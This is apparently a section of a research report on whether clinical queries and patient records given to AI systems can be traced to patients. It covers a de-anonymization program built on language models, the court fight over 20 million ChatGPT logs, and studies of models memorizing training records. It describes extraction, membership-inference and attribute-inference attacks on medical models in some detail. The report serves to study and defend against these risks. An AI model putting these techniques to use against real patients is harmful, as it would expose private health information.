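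Web search is hard to study because nobody outside the search company knows how it ranks results. For their larger tests, Lermen and colleagues therefore gave the program a fixed list of candidates. In outline, it summarized what each person's writing revealed, searched the list for similar profiles, compared the closest ones and kept only the matches it was confident about. They tried it on three kinds of pair:

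- Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles
- accounts belonging to the same people in different film communities on Reddit, a discussion site
- two halves of one person's Reddit history, split by date

The program's best result was 68 percent recall at 90 percent precision. The best older method, which did not use language models, matched almost nobody at that precision.

At 99 percent precision, the program matched 45.1 percent of Hacker News members to their LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8 percent of people across the film communities. A LinkedIn profile lists employers and skills, which Hacker News members often discuss, whereas two sets of comments about films may have little in common except the writer's taste in films.

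The test closest to a query log used 125 interviews in which an AI model asked scientists how they used AI in their research. Anthropic, an AI company, had published the transcripts after partly redacting them. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the speakers in 33 interviews in which the scientists talked about their past research. Their program gave 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be right, which is 27 percent of the 33 interviews and 7 percent of all 125. They checked the names by hand without a definite answer key, so they are uncertain about the true rate. An earlier attack on the same interviews recovered six identities from 24 attempts.

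These rates do not apply directly to clinical queries, for three reasons. First, the people studied were probably easier to identify than most. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity. The scientists had also published papers under their own names about the work they described. Most patients' illnesses have no such public record.

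Another reason is that most of the tests assumed that every person had a match on the list. Among 1,000 such people, a program with 68 percent recall and 90 percent precision would name 680 correctly and about 76 wrongly. If only 100 of the 1,000 were on the list, and the program made wrong guesses at the same overall rate, it would name 68 correctly and still about 76 wrongly, so more than half of its answers would be false. The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to ordinary profiles, but the share of correct answers still depends on how many patients have something public to match.

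Third, the program identifies the writer of the text. In a doctor's log, that is the doctor, whose name the service usually has anyway. Each patient appears in a few lines of clinical shorthand, with none of the opinions and habits that the program used to connect accounts. Lermen and colleagues' results therefore matter most for patients who discuss their health, jobs and families with a general chatbot over months or years, because their logs, even without names, are much more like a Hacker News history than a hospital record.

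### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit has forced judges to decide whether outsiders may read chatbot logs that the company has de-identified. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organizations later joined. The publishers want logs that could show how ChatGPT used their articles (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

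In May 2025, the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion of OpenAI's tens of billions of conversations. They later asked for 120 million but agreed to 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the sample was drawn at random from ordinary consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. It excluded the versions of ChatGPT sold to businesses and universities. The sample could therefore include a case that a doctor pasted into a personal account in 2023, but not one pasted into a hospital's business account.

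In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those related to the publishers' articles. The publishers' expert had estimated that these made up between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. The publishers still asked for the full sample, and on November 7, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted their request. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why its users were not protected by its own "exhaustive de-identification" and a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence.

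In a letter of November 14, OpenAI (2025) replied that the judge had misunderstood its de-identification process. It said the process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details. It also objected to the publishers calling the process "anonymization." In a later footnote, OpenAI said it would try to strengthen the process if it had to hand over the whole sample.

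OpenAI also argued that an earlier case, in which music publishers sued Anthropic, was a poor guide. Anthropic had provided 5 million records in that case, each consisting of one prompt and the model's answer. In its updated objection of December 10, OpenAI (2025) said that Anthropic had volunteered those records and that its own sample contained whole conversations, each with several such pairs. Whole conversations matter for patients because 350 men fit a single exchange about Query A, but the rest of the conversation might narrow them to one.

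Both sides had reasons to argue as they did. OpenAI had an incentive to emphasize how much its de-identification left behind, because it wanted to limit the evidence against it. Its description of what the process removes is still good evidence, because it gave that description in sworn statements and says the publishers never disputed it. The Times had resisted handing over about 82,000 of its own staff's chatbot logs because they might contain sensitive information.

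Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that Wang refused to reconsider in early December. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. She also found that conversations unrelated to the news could be relevant to OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair.

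On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. He held that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, and that the law did not require her to choose the least intrusive option. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 decision that protected people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. Stein found ChatGPT users' privacy interest much weaker because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning fits a patient who types her own question, but in Query A the man's doctor gave OpenAI the information.

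A judge in the same district had ruled the other way in 2021, in a case about Noom, a weight-loss app. The plaintiffs wanted users' chats with its automated coach, which covered subjects such as food anxieties and stress. As OpenAI recounted in its November filing, that judge ordered the parties to use search terms first, so that the plaintiffs would see only relevant chats. Wang considered the Noom decision a poor comparison because she thought all 20 million ChatGPT logs were relevant.

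### How much each safeguard protects a patient

The courts had to decide whether the disclosure was proportionate to the needs of the lawsuit, which is a different question from whether anyone could recognize a patient. The three safeguards affect the risk of recognition in quite different ways.

Sampling breaks up account histories. If OpenAI had 20 billion conversations, the sample included 1 in 1,000. Someone with 200 conversations would have about an 18 percent chance of having at least one in the sample, and about a 2 percent chance of having two or more. A reader could therefore rarely combine many conversations to build a picture of one person, as reporters did with AOL searches. But each sampled conversation is kept whole, so the details that accumulate within it remain.

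De-identification removes names and contact details, which keeps a casual reader from recognizing the patient, but OpenAI's description suggests it was not built to remove a rare diagnosis or an unusual medical history. The process may have improved before the handover, since OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes one intended to remove or mask "other private information" as well as personal identifiers.

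The protective order and the access rules limit who can see the conversations. OpenAI planned to give access to the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants, and says it set up controls to stop them from copying or printing data that is not directly relevant to the case. These people have no obvious interest in finding patients. For someone like the woman in Query B, limited access is probably the most important of the three safeguards, because it still works when the text identifies her. But it depends on people obeying the rules, and it would end if a conversation became public in a court filing.

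OpenAI complied with the ruling, but on July 9, 2026, the news organizations asked the court to punish it for allegedly hiding evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), adds that they also alleged OpenAI had already gathered about 78 million de-identified conversations for internal checks, and that it had redacted the 20 million so heavily that they were unusable.

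These are allegations by one side in a lawsuit. If the complaint about redaction is right, OpenAI protected users better than its letters implied but removed much of the data's value as evidence. The company also had a large de-identified log well before any court asked for one, if the claim about the 78 million is right. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the underlying case was still awaiting a ruling in early November.

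### A public set of rewritten questions

The 20 million ChatGPT conversations went to a few lawyers and consultants under a court order, but anyone can download Real-POCQi, the set of OpenEvidence questions that Feng and colleagues published. Its makers therefore had to protect patients by changing the data rather than by restricting who could read it.

They started with more than seven million queries from a single week and prepared the data in stages:

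1. They excluded any question that might contain protected health information.
2. They excluded follow-up questions, so that every item stood alone.
3. They also dropped questions in other languages and requests for tasks such as translation or summarizing.
4. They drew 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, 3,600 in total.
5. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, lightly rewrite every question to remove identifiable information while keeping the clinical content.

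The published set contains the 620 questions that at least one physician rated in their comparison of AI tools.

Real-POCQi leaves out follow-up questions, so a reader can't combine the psoriasis mentioned in one question with the glaucoma mentioned in the next. The questions are also rewritten, so someone who has seen the doctor's original wording can't simply search for it. A program checks for identifiers in both the first and last stages, so the last check can remove an identifier that the first missed.

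The published week is also much less useful for identifying a patient without the clinic, which was known in the earlier calculation. Readers know that the questions came from US physicians in one week of June 2026. If Query A were in the set, about 60,000 American men would fit its text, and about 6,000 of them would have seen a doctor that week.

Query B would be less safe, because the rewriting would keep the name of the rare disease. If one in ten of the 24 American women who fit the description saw a doctor that week, only two or three candidates would remain. A reader would still need to know who they were, and the filter for protected health information might have excluded the question. A cautious publisher could leave such questions out, as Australia's health department did with its rarest services. Losing a few would make little difference to a set of 620 questions meant to test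 AI tools.

These steps change only the published copy, not OpenEvidence's own log.

### How long companies keep chats

How much a log can reveal depends partly on how long the company keeps it. TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT chats could be less private than you thought* reports that OpenAI removes deleted conversations, and chats that users set as "temporary", within 30 days. Other chats can stay much longer. The court's sample included some that were about three years old when OpenAI handed them over.

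A lawsuit can override these rules. For part of 2025, a court order in the copyright case required OpenAI to keep even the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order and has since resumed deleting such chats, but it held the older ones separately under a legal hold. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* said the company might have avoided the privacy dispute by collecting less data and keeping it for less time.

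OpenAI says it wants to reduce its own access as well. In November 2025, it announced plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that nobody else, including OpenAI, could read them. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse and pass a few cases to human reviewers. Meanwhile, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies now review millions of conversations without users' consent, a claim not yet tested in court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

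OpenAI quotes its representative as saying in December 2025 that users can opt out of having their chats used to train future models. Chats remain available for training until the account holder opts out. A patient who asks about her own illness can do this herself, but the man in Query A can't because the account is his doctor's. He may not know that the doctor asked a chatbot about him.

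## Whether a model trained on patient records memorizes patients

A chat that stays available for training can end up in a model as well as in a log. Deleting the chat later does not undo the training, and people who have no access to the log can query the model. The fourth premise of the case for de-identification is that this is harmless because training extracts patterns from records, not the records themselves.

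During training, a model reads a text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. Adjustments that help with many records reinforce one another, which is how a model learns that doctors often prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes. But training also favors predicting a single record correctly, and a model can do that by memorizing the record, which means retaining its specific details.

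### Medical knowledge and memory of a patient

It is hard to tell whether a model has memorized a patient or learned medicine, because a model that has learned medicine will often guess a patient's diagnosis correctly. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. If the model is given the patient's cough and weight loss and suggests tuberculosis, it is using general medical knowledge. If it is given only the patient's high blood pressure and knee pain and still suggests tuberculosis, because that patient's record was in the training data, it has leaked a diagnosis.

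Researchers usually separate memorization from general knowledge by running the same test on patients in the training data and patients whose records the developer kept out. If the model guesses diagnoses equally well for both groups, it is using general knowledge. If it guesses better for patients in the training data, that is a sign of memorization. Several of the best-known results lack this comparison, which makes them harder to interpret.

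### How researchers test for memorization

Researchers use four main tests, which differ in what the tester already has:

- **Verbatim extraction.** The tester gives the model the opening of a training record and checks whether it continues with the same words. A common threshold is a run of 30 identical tokens.
- **Membership inference.** The tester has a record and judges from the model's behavior whether it was in the training data. A model usually finds text it has trained on a little more predictable than similar new text.
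- **Attribute inference.** The tester prompts the model with some facts about a patient and looks for a missing one in its output.
- **The canary test.** The tester plants a random marker in the training data, then measures how strongly the model favors it over markers that were never there.

Membership inference reveals only that a record was used to train a model, so how much it matters depends on the training data. If a developer trained a model only on the records of an HIV clinic, knowing that a person's record was among them would amount to knowing the diagnosis.

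The canary test gives the cleanest measurement, because no amount of medical knowledge helps a model guess a random number. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced it along with a score called exposure. The tester lists every marker that could have been planted, has the model score how likely each one is, and sorts them from most to least likely. The planted marker's place in that list is its rank. Then

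exposure = log₂(number of possible markers) − log₂(rank)

In one of their experiments, the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The trained model ranked the planted number first, and log₂ of 1 is 0, so its exposure was about 29.9, the highest possible. If the number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9. A number the model had never seen would typically rank near the middle, for an exposure of about 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

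A secret can have high exposure without being the model's most likely output. In this experiment, the model's most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number began with 2. An attacker would have had to search through many possibilities or know the first few digits. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted one invented social security number in a collection of financial news. Given the number's first two to four digits, a model trained on that collection completed it.

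### Why repetition and small data sets raise the risk

Repetition has the clearest influence on memorization. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, trained a small model to rewrite emails and planted four-digit codes among the examples. The highest possible exposure, 13.29, means that the model ranks the planted code first among the 10,000 possible codes. Codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 4, or a rank of about 625. Codes that appeared 16 times typically ranked first, and the model often wrote them out in full.

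Medical records are repetitive because clinicians copy text from one note into the next and edit it slightly. Those edits do little to prevent a model from memorizing the text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that an altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. At that rate, five slightly different versions of a patient's history would add about as much as four identical ones, and software that deletes only exact duplicates would leave all five in place.

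Repetition only partly explains memorization. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on German hospital letters and found that how often a name appeared in the letters explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times as large.

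Developers usually pass over the same data several times, so even a record that appears once gets repeated. If they continue too long, the model starts to overfit, meaning it keeps improving on the training records while getting worse on new ones. Avoiding overfitting helps but is not enough to prevent memorization. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, exposure peaked when the model performed best on new text, which is when a careful developer would stop training.

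Small data sets make memorization worse. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task, often uses only a few thousand examples and goes over them repeatedly, so each record has far more influence than it would among billions. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports the same pattern in generators of medical images, which memorized less with larger data sets and more with overtraining.

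Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, is at the other extreme. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in its training data, which contained billions of word sequences from users' emails. They found no detectable memorization of canaries that appeared only once. Even those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for the researchers' extraction method to recover them.

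### An early test that found little

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) was the first careful test on clinical notes, and its results were reassuring. The researchers used MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive care records. They replaced the removed names with invented ones, so that they could publish the experiment without exposing anyone, and trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on the notes. Then they gave the model each patient's name in a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ..." and had it rank thousands of conditions.

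They scored the rankings by AUC, as the New York researchers did for home districts, but on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. The model scored 0.61, while simply ranking the conditions by how common they were, without using the patient's name, scored 0.93. Putting the patient's name in every sentence of the training notes made almost no difference.

Lehman and colleagues gave good reasons not to rely on this result. Only about a tenth of the notes mentioned the patient's name, so the model had little chance to connect names with diseases. BERT is also poor at writing continuous text, which later attacks rely on to extract what models have memorized. When the researchers had it generate text, the results were inconclusive. They advised others to share only models trained on de-identified notes.

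### Models that repeat hospital notes

Newer models write fluently, and they repeat much more of their training text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) tested several of them, including Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on medical literature and the MIMIC notes. When given the first 50 tokens of MIMIC-III notes, Me-LLaMA produced a continuation with at least 30 consecutive tokens identical to the original in 15.3 percent of cases. A 7-billion-parameter general model from the same family did so in 0.1 percent.

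This is the most direct evidence against the fourth premise, because the MIMIC-III notes were already de-identified. The model still learned the sentences around the removed names, though the sentences it repeated had no names in them.

Li and colleagues also ran a test with real identifiers. They took about 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, without de-identifying them, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 10,000 of them to suggest diagnoses. The training was useful: the model's first suggestion was right 54.8 percent of the time, up from 48.6 percent. It also increased copying:

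| Opening text supplied | Runs of 30 identical tokens before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

A model that had never seen these records still matched 7.2 percent of them when given 500 tokens (middle column), probably because hospital notes use so many stock phrases. Subtracting that from the figure in the last column leaves about 21 percentage points that came from fine-tuning.

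Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model produced 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names belong to clinicians, and the paper's example is a doctor who signed a report. The paper does not compare this total with results from the model before fine-tuning, which could have guessed some ages correctly. The total therefore does not show that 3,192 patients were exposed, but a model that reproduces even some patients' names is unsafe to share.

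Li and colleagues then read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original notes and found 98 further details that they considered sensitive but fall outside the usual definitions of identifiers. Many are mild, including 32 that showed who had given the medical history, such as a daughter, and 29 that concerned findings such as a spinal condition. But 19 described a history of alcohol, tobacco or drug use, which Safe Harbor would also allow to remain.

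Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a medical model, before and after fine-tuning it on exam questions as its developers had done. When given 500 tokens of opening text, both versions repeated 87 percent of the guideline passages that at least one of them repeated. Clinical guidelines are public, and memorizing them is useful, but the result suggests that a company can't rely on further training to remove a patient's record from a model.

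### What the attacker has to know

In all of these extraction tests, the tester already had the beginning of the patient's record, which few real attackers have. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, therefore varied what the attacker knew.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices in the United States. The notes were not de-identified. They included only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV, depression or a past abortion, to estimate the worst case. As in the HIV clinic example, just confirming that someone was in this data set would reveal something private.

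When the prompt contained only facts an acquaintance might know, such as the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children, the model repeated almost nothing and revealed sensitive diagnoses no more often than chance. But when the prompt gave the patient's name, birth date, most recent visit date, doctor and practice, the model repeated text from the patient's notes in 95.9 percent of its outputs, drawing on an average of 2.8 different notes. Billing staff, family members or anyone who saw an appointment reminder could know the details in that prompt. The model also distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who had not with an AUC of 0.91. For HIV, the AUC was 0.82.

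Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36 percent of the matching tokens were unrevealing template language, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have. The other 64 percent were not template language, and the diagnosis scores do not depend on exact wording.

This attack needs a name in the training data. Each note began with the visit details, so a prompt containing those details resembled the start of the patient's note, and the model continued it. Safe Harbor would have removed the name, the birth date and the day of the visit from every note, so an attacker who typed them in would have matched nothing. Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a second model on de-identified copies of the same notes, so nobody knows how much leakage would have remained, but their result for prompts without visit details suggests that it would have been far lower.

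An attacker targeting a model trained on de-identified text has to use the remaining facts to look up a patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested this approach on EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive care collection that also covers other hospital patients. A coded record is a list of standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, with no sentences. The researchers gave the model the first part of a patient's record, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had it generate the rest many times. The table shows how well the model separated patients who had each kind of condition from those who did not, measured as AUC.

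| What the attacker supplied | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged a patient when the model produced the sensitive diagnosis in more than 30 percent of attempts. They flagged no patients when the model was given only age. When it was given 50 codes, they flagged 23 patients for infectious disease, 162 for substance abuse and 202 for mental health conditions.

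These rising scores are an upper limit on leakage, since a doctor who read 50 entries from a patient's chart would also guess better than one who knew only the patient's age. In one flagged case, the record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell and the model predicted HIV, which is sound medical reasoning. In another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls had made a short visit to the emergency department, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of attempts. The researchers found this suspicious because the record gave no clear sign of drinking. But heavy drinking is a well-known cause of falls, so even this may be an inference any clinician could make.

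To investigate such cases, they changed the patient's age and ran the test again. They argue that if changing only a personal detail makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorized the patient. This is not conclusive either, because many illnesses become more or less common with age.

Their tests also included the situation in Query B. They prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data, then looked for sensitive conditions in the output. Most scores were low. The two that worried them came from rare codes for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Both are sensitive diagnoses themselves, so the model may only have been restating the prompt.

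### A large test with patients held out

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) dealt with the main uncertainty in these results in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* by also testing patients held out of training. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the coded MIMIC-IV records of 228,508 patients and ran three tests.

In the first, they had the model reconstruct the next 100 codes in a patient's record. Its accuracy rose as it was given more of the record, whether or not the patient was in the training data. With the most context, its accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for patients in the training data than for held-out patients.

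The next test used 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients, all with depression. The researchers gave the model just enough of each record to make the prompt unique in the training data, and generated 20 continuations per patient. At the point in training when the model performed best, depression appeared in 16.4 percent of continuations for training patients and 16.8 percent for held-out patients. These unique prompts therefore did not help the model recall the diagnosis. But the prompts were deliberately short, and in about a third of these patients depression first appeared so late in the record that the test could easily have missed it.

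In the canary test, each patient's record ended with one of two random markers, A or B, and a matching model trained on these records. Given the rest of the record, the model recovered the right marker with an AUC of 0.549, compared with 0.500, or chance, for held-out patients. Since the markers were random, the difference can only come from memorization, but it is small. The model gave one marker more than a 55 percent probability for 52,840 patients, and that marker was correct for 58 percent of them. It gave a marker more than a 75 percent probability for only two patients, and it was wrong about one of them.

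A weak result like this could mean that the test is insensitive. To check, Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfit a model on only 1,000 patients. It scored 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorization. The same model scored 0.500 on held-out patients.

Membership tests have found similarly faint signals. Tonekaboni and colleagues could not reliably tell training patients from others, even when they had long stretches of each record. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025), a work in progress, reports "limited but measurable" leakage from a model trained on clinical text.

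### Why the results differ so much

A rate of 95.9 percent and a score barely above chance can both be right, because the studies differ in almost everything that affects memorization.

The form of the data is probably the biggest difference. Clinical notes contain names, phrasing and copied paragraphs specific to one patient. Stibbe and colleagues' records contained no names, used a vocabulary of 4,509 codes, and gave the time between events instead of dates. They were also much shorter, averaging 1,269 tokens per patient compared with about 37,000 in Ronaghi and colleagues' notes, although a medical code often carries more information than a word fragment.

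Larger models also seem to memorize more. Ronaghi and colleagues' model had about 180 times as many parameters as Stibbe and colleagues' model, and Li and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron repeated clinical guidelines about twice as often as the 7-billion-parameter one. But size alone does not determine memorization. Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning increased the number of names they could extract from most small models, but not consistently from those with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

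How much a model memorizes depends on both the number of training passes and the size of the data set. A model with 49.5 million parameters has about 217 per patient when trained on 228,508 patients, but 49,500 per patient when trained on 1,000, so it can more easily fit the particulars of the smaller group. Li and colleagues found that one publicly released medical model repeated 30-token runs from 18.2 percent of the exam questions it had trained on. When they trained the same model again with ordinary settings, the rate was 3 percent, and they suspect that its developers had trained the original for too long.

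Some attacks are easy, such as having the model continue a note from its opening, while others are hard, such as getting a diagnosis from a patient's age. A high extraction rate mostly shows a hospital what could happen if someone with part of a record, or an insider with visit details, used the model to get the rest. Tests that start from public facts better represent what a stranger could do, and they have found very little.

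### From a remembered record to a named patient

Even when a model repeats part of a de-identified record, the reader has only a piece of text about an unnamed person. To expose a patient, an attacker must succeed twice, by getting the model to reproduce something specific from the record and by linking it to a name. The chance of exposure is

(chance that the model reproduces a revealing passage) × (chance of linking that passage to the patient)

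As an illustration, if a model repeats de-identified notes at Me-LLaMA's rate of about 15 percent, and 64 percent of the repeated text is revealing, as in Ronaghi and colleagues' study, the recall chance is about 10 percent. The chances of linkage are based on the anonymity sets of the two invented patients, assuming the attacker has a list naming everyone who fits each description.

| Patient in the training data | Recall | Linkage | Both |
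|---|---|---|---|
| Query A, region known | 10% | 0.3% (1 in 350) | 0.03% |
| Query B, country known | 10% | 4% (1 in 24) | 0.4% |
| Query B, region known | 10% | 87% | 9% |

Once the attacker knows the region of the woman in Query B, her safety depends almost entirely on the model not repeating her record.

The 10 percent figure is much too high an estimate of a stranger's chance of getting a revealing passage. It comes from tests that gave the model the first 50 tokens of the actual note, and someone who has those may not need the model. If a stranger's chance were 1 in 1,000, the last row would fall from 9 percent to about 0.09 percent. No study has measured that chance for a de-identified note about a rare disease.

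Multiplying the two chances also assumes they are unrelated, but the unusual details that make a record easy to link could also make it easier or harder to recall. When generating records freely, the model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the training data, which would help the woman in Query B. However, a model that has seen only a few records about her disease has little else to draw on when someone asks it for a typical case.

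Attackers also have to tell real patients from the realistic ones that models invent, and someone outside the company can't look up which passages are real. Membership inference, which estimates whether a passage was in the training data, can help. Lehman and colleagues recount that an earlier attack on GPT-2, a general-purpose model, picked out training passages with up to 67 percent precision, so about a third of its picks were wrong even at best. Linking an invented passage to a real person would harm someone whose record was never in the training data.

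Some passages contain details that can be matched to public sources. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing*, which used de-identified notes to train a generator of artificial ones, gives the example of a sentence saying that "the accident was widely reported in the press". Someone who also had a date or place could try to identify the patient by searching newspapers, as Sweeney did with hospital records. Mr. Keller's ferry would allow the same kind of search. If the model's weights are public, the search can happen years later, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

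### What is known about training on queries

None of these studies trained a model on clinical queries. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on how chat models learn from text that users type.

When a company fine-tunes a model on conversations, it often scores only the model's answers. The model reads the user's question but is not rewarded for predicting it. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI studied this arrangement with customer questions to a bank. They added a four-digit reference code to the answers in some examples and varied whether the code also appeared in the question.

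When the question contained the code, the model learned to copy it into its answer and barely memorized it. Median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, close to what an unseen code would get. When the researchers replaced the code in the question with a new one, the model copied the new one every time. When they blanked out the code, so that the model could get it right only by remembering it, exposure typically reached its maximum of 13.29 within 16 appearances.

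This is mostly reassuring for clinical queries. An answer to Query A that mentions his age and diseases only repeats what the doctor typed, so training on it does little to make the model memorize him. But the finding also shows how de-identification can backfire. Suppose a doctor pastes in Mr. Keller's note and the model's answer recommends that Ruth set out his tablets each morning. If the company's software removes "Ruth" from the note but misses it in the answer, the model has to predict a name that the question no longer contains, as with the blanked-out code. A name that appeared only once among millions of conversations would probably not be memorized, like the rarest canaries in Smart Compose, but a long conversation about one patient could repeat the name many times.

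Schwarzschild and colleagues' employer benefits from findings that make training on chats look safe, but they are frank about the limits of such tests. Canary codes that appeared late in training could be much more exposed than those that appeared early, and adding more canaries changed the scores of those already there. The researchers warn that low risk in one test does not show low risk in another.

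In a similar test on real clinical text, Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write a follow-up plan. Patients' names appeared in the input but did not belong in the answer. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the right one. Their smallest Llama model did so once before fine-tuning and once after. When they also supplied the name's first letter, correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but covered only 15 different names both times. The model may have become more likely to offer a few common names, which would be a much smaller leak than a list of patients. Other models showed small increases or none.

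A company could also use a query log in a way these experiments did not test, by feeding whole conversations into the earlier stage of training, where the model learns to predict all of the text, including what the user typed. The studies that trained models on hospital notes in this way found the most copying. Queries would probably leak less, because a typical question is short and appears once, whereas Ronaghi and colleagues had an average of 14 notes per patient. If a doctor pasted the same note with each new question about a patient, the data would be closer to theirs.

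Outsiders can't determine whether the commercial models that doctors use memorize patients, because testing for memorization requires knowing what was in the training data or planting canaries (made-up entries) in it. Google tested Smart Compose with canaries before relying on it with users' email, and could add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on each person's influence, where the tests showed a need. A company that trains on medical chats could likewise plant invented patients with invented rare diseases and report how many of them the model reproduces.

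## How privacy laws decide when health data stop being identifiable

A company has little legal reason to test a model for memorized patients, or to guard a query log, once the law stops treating the data as information about a person. HIPAA in the United States and the main data protection law in Europe both cover data only while the data contain identifiers or someone can link them to a person. Lawmakers have in effect accepted the conclusion of the case for de-identification, that rules with this scope cover the risk to patients. They disagree about how to tell when data can no longer be linked to a person, and about which organizations have to check.

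### A list, a level of risk and a question about means

Safe Harbor uses a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier, and a hospital that applies it does not have to find out what other information a recipient could match with the remaining data.

Applying even a list takes some judgment when the data are sentences. According to HHS, a hospital must remove a remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. It may keep the phrase "Newark, NJ" in an intake note if nothing shows whether that is the patient's home or the site of a car accident. A hospital that followed the university example would probably also delete the mention of the ferry from Mr. Keller's note, but a person would have to notice it.

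Expert Determination replaces the list with a judged level of risk. HHS suggests that experts start by considering three things about each detail:

- whether it stays the same over time, so that other sources would show it too
- whether a source that pairs it with names exists, and who can get that source
- how few people share it

A birth date is risky on all three counts. A blood sugar reading may be unusual, but it changes from day to day and rarely appears next to a name outside a clinic. The diagnoses in Query A fall in between, since they last for years but the records linking them to names are mostly held by insurers, hospitals and pharmacies.

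An expert can also consider several releases together. HHS describes a hospital that wants to share one file with detailed locations and five-year age bands, and another with broad locations and ages in days. The expert must make sure that nobody can merge the two to identify a patient, or require an agreement as a further safeguard. The same check, which Safe Harbor does not include, would reveal the risk in a log where one question mentions a man's psoriasis and the next mentions his glaucoma.

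The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else could identify them with means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and the available technology. The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove and no option for expert certification.

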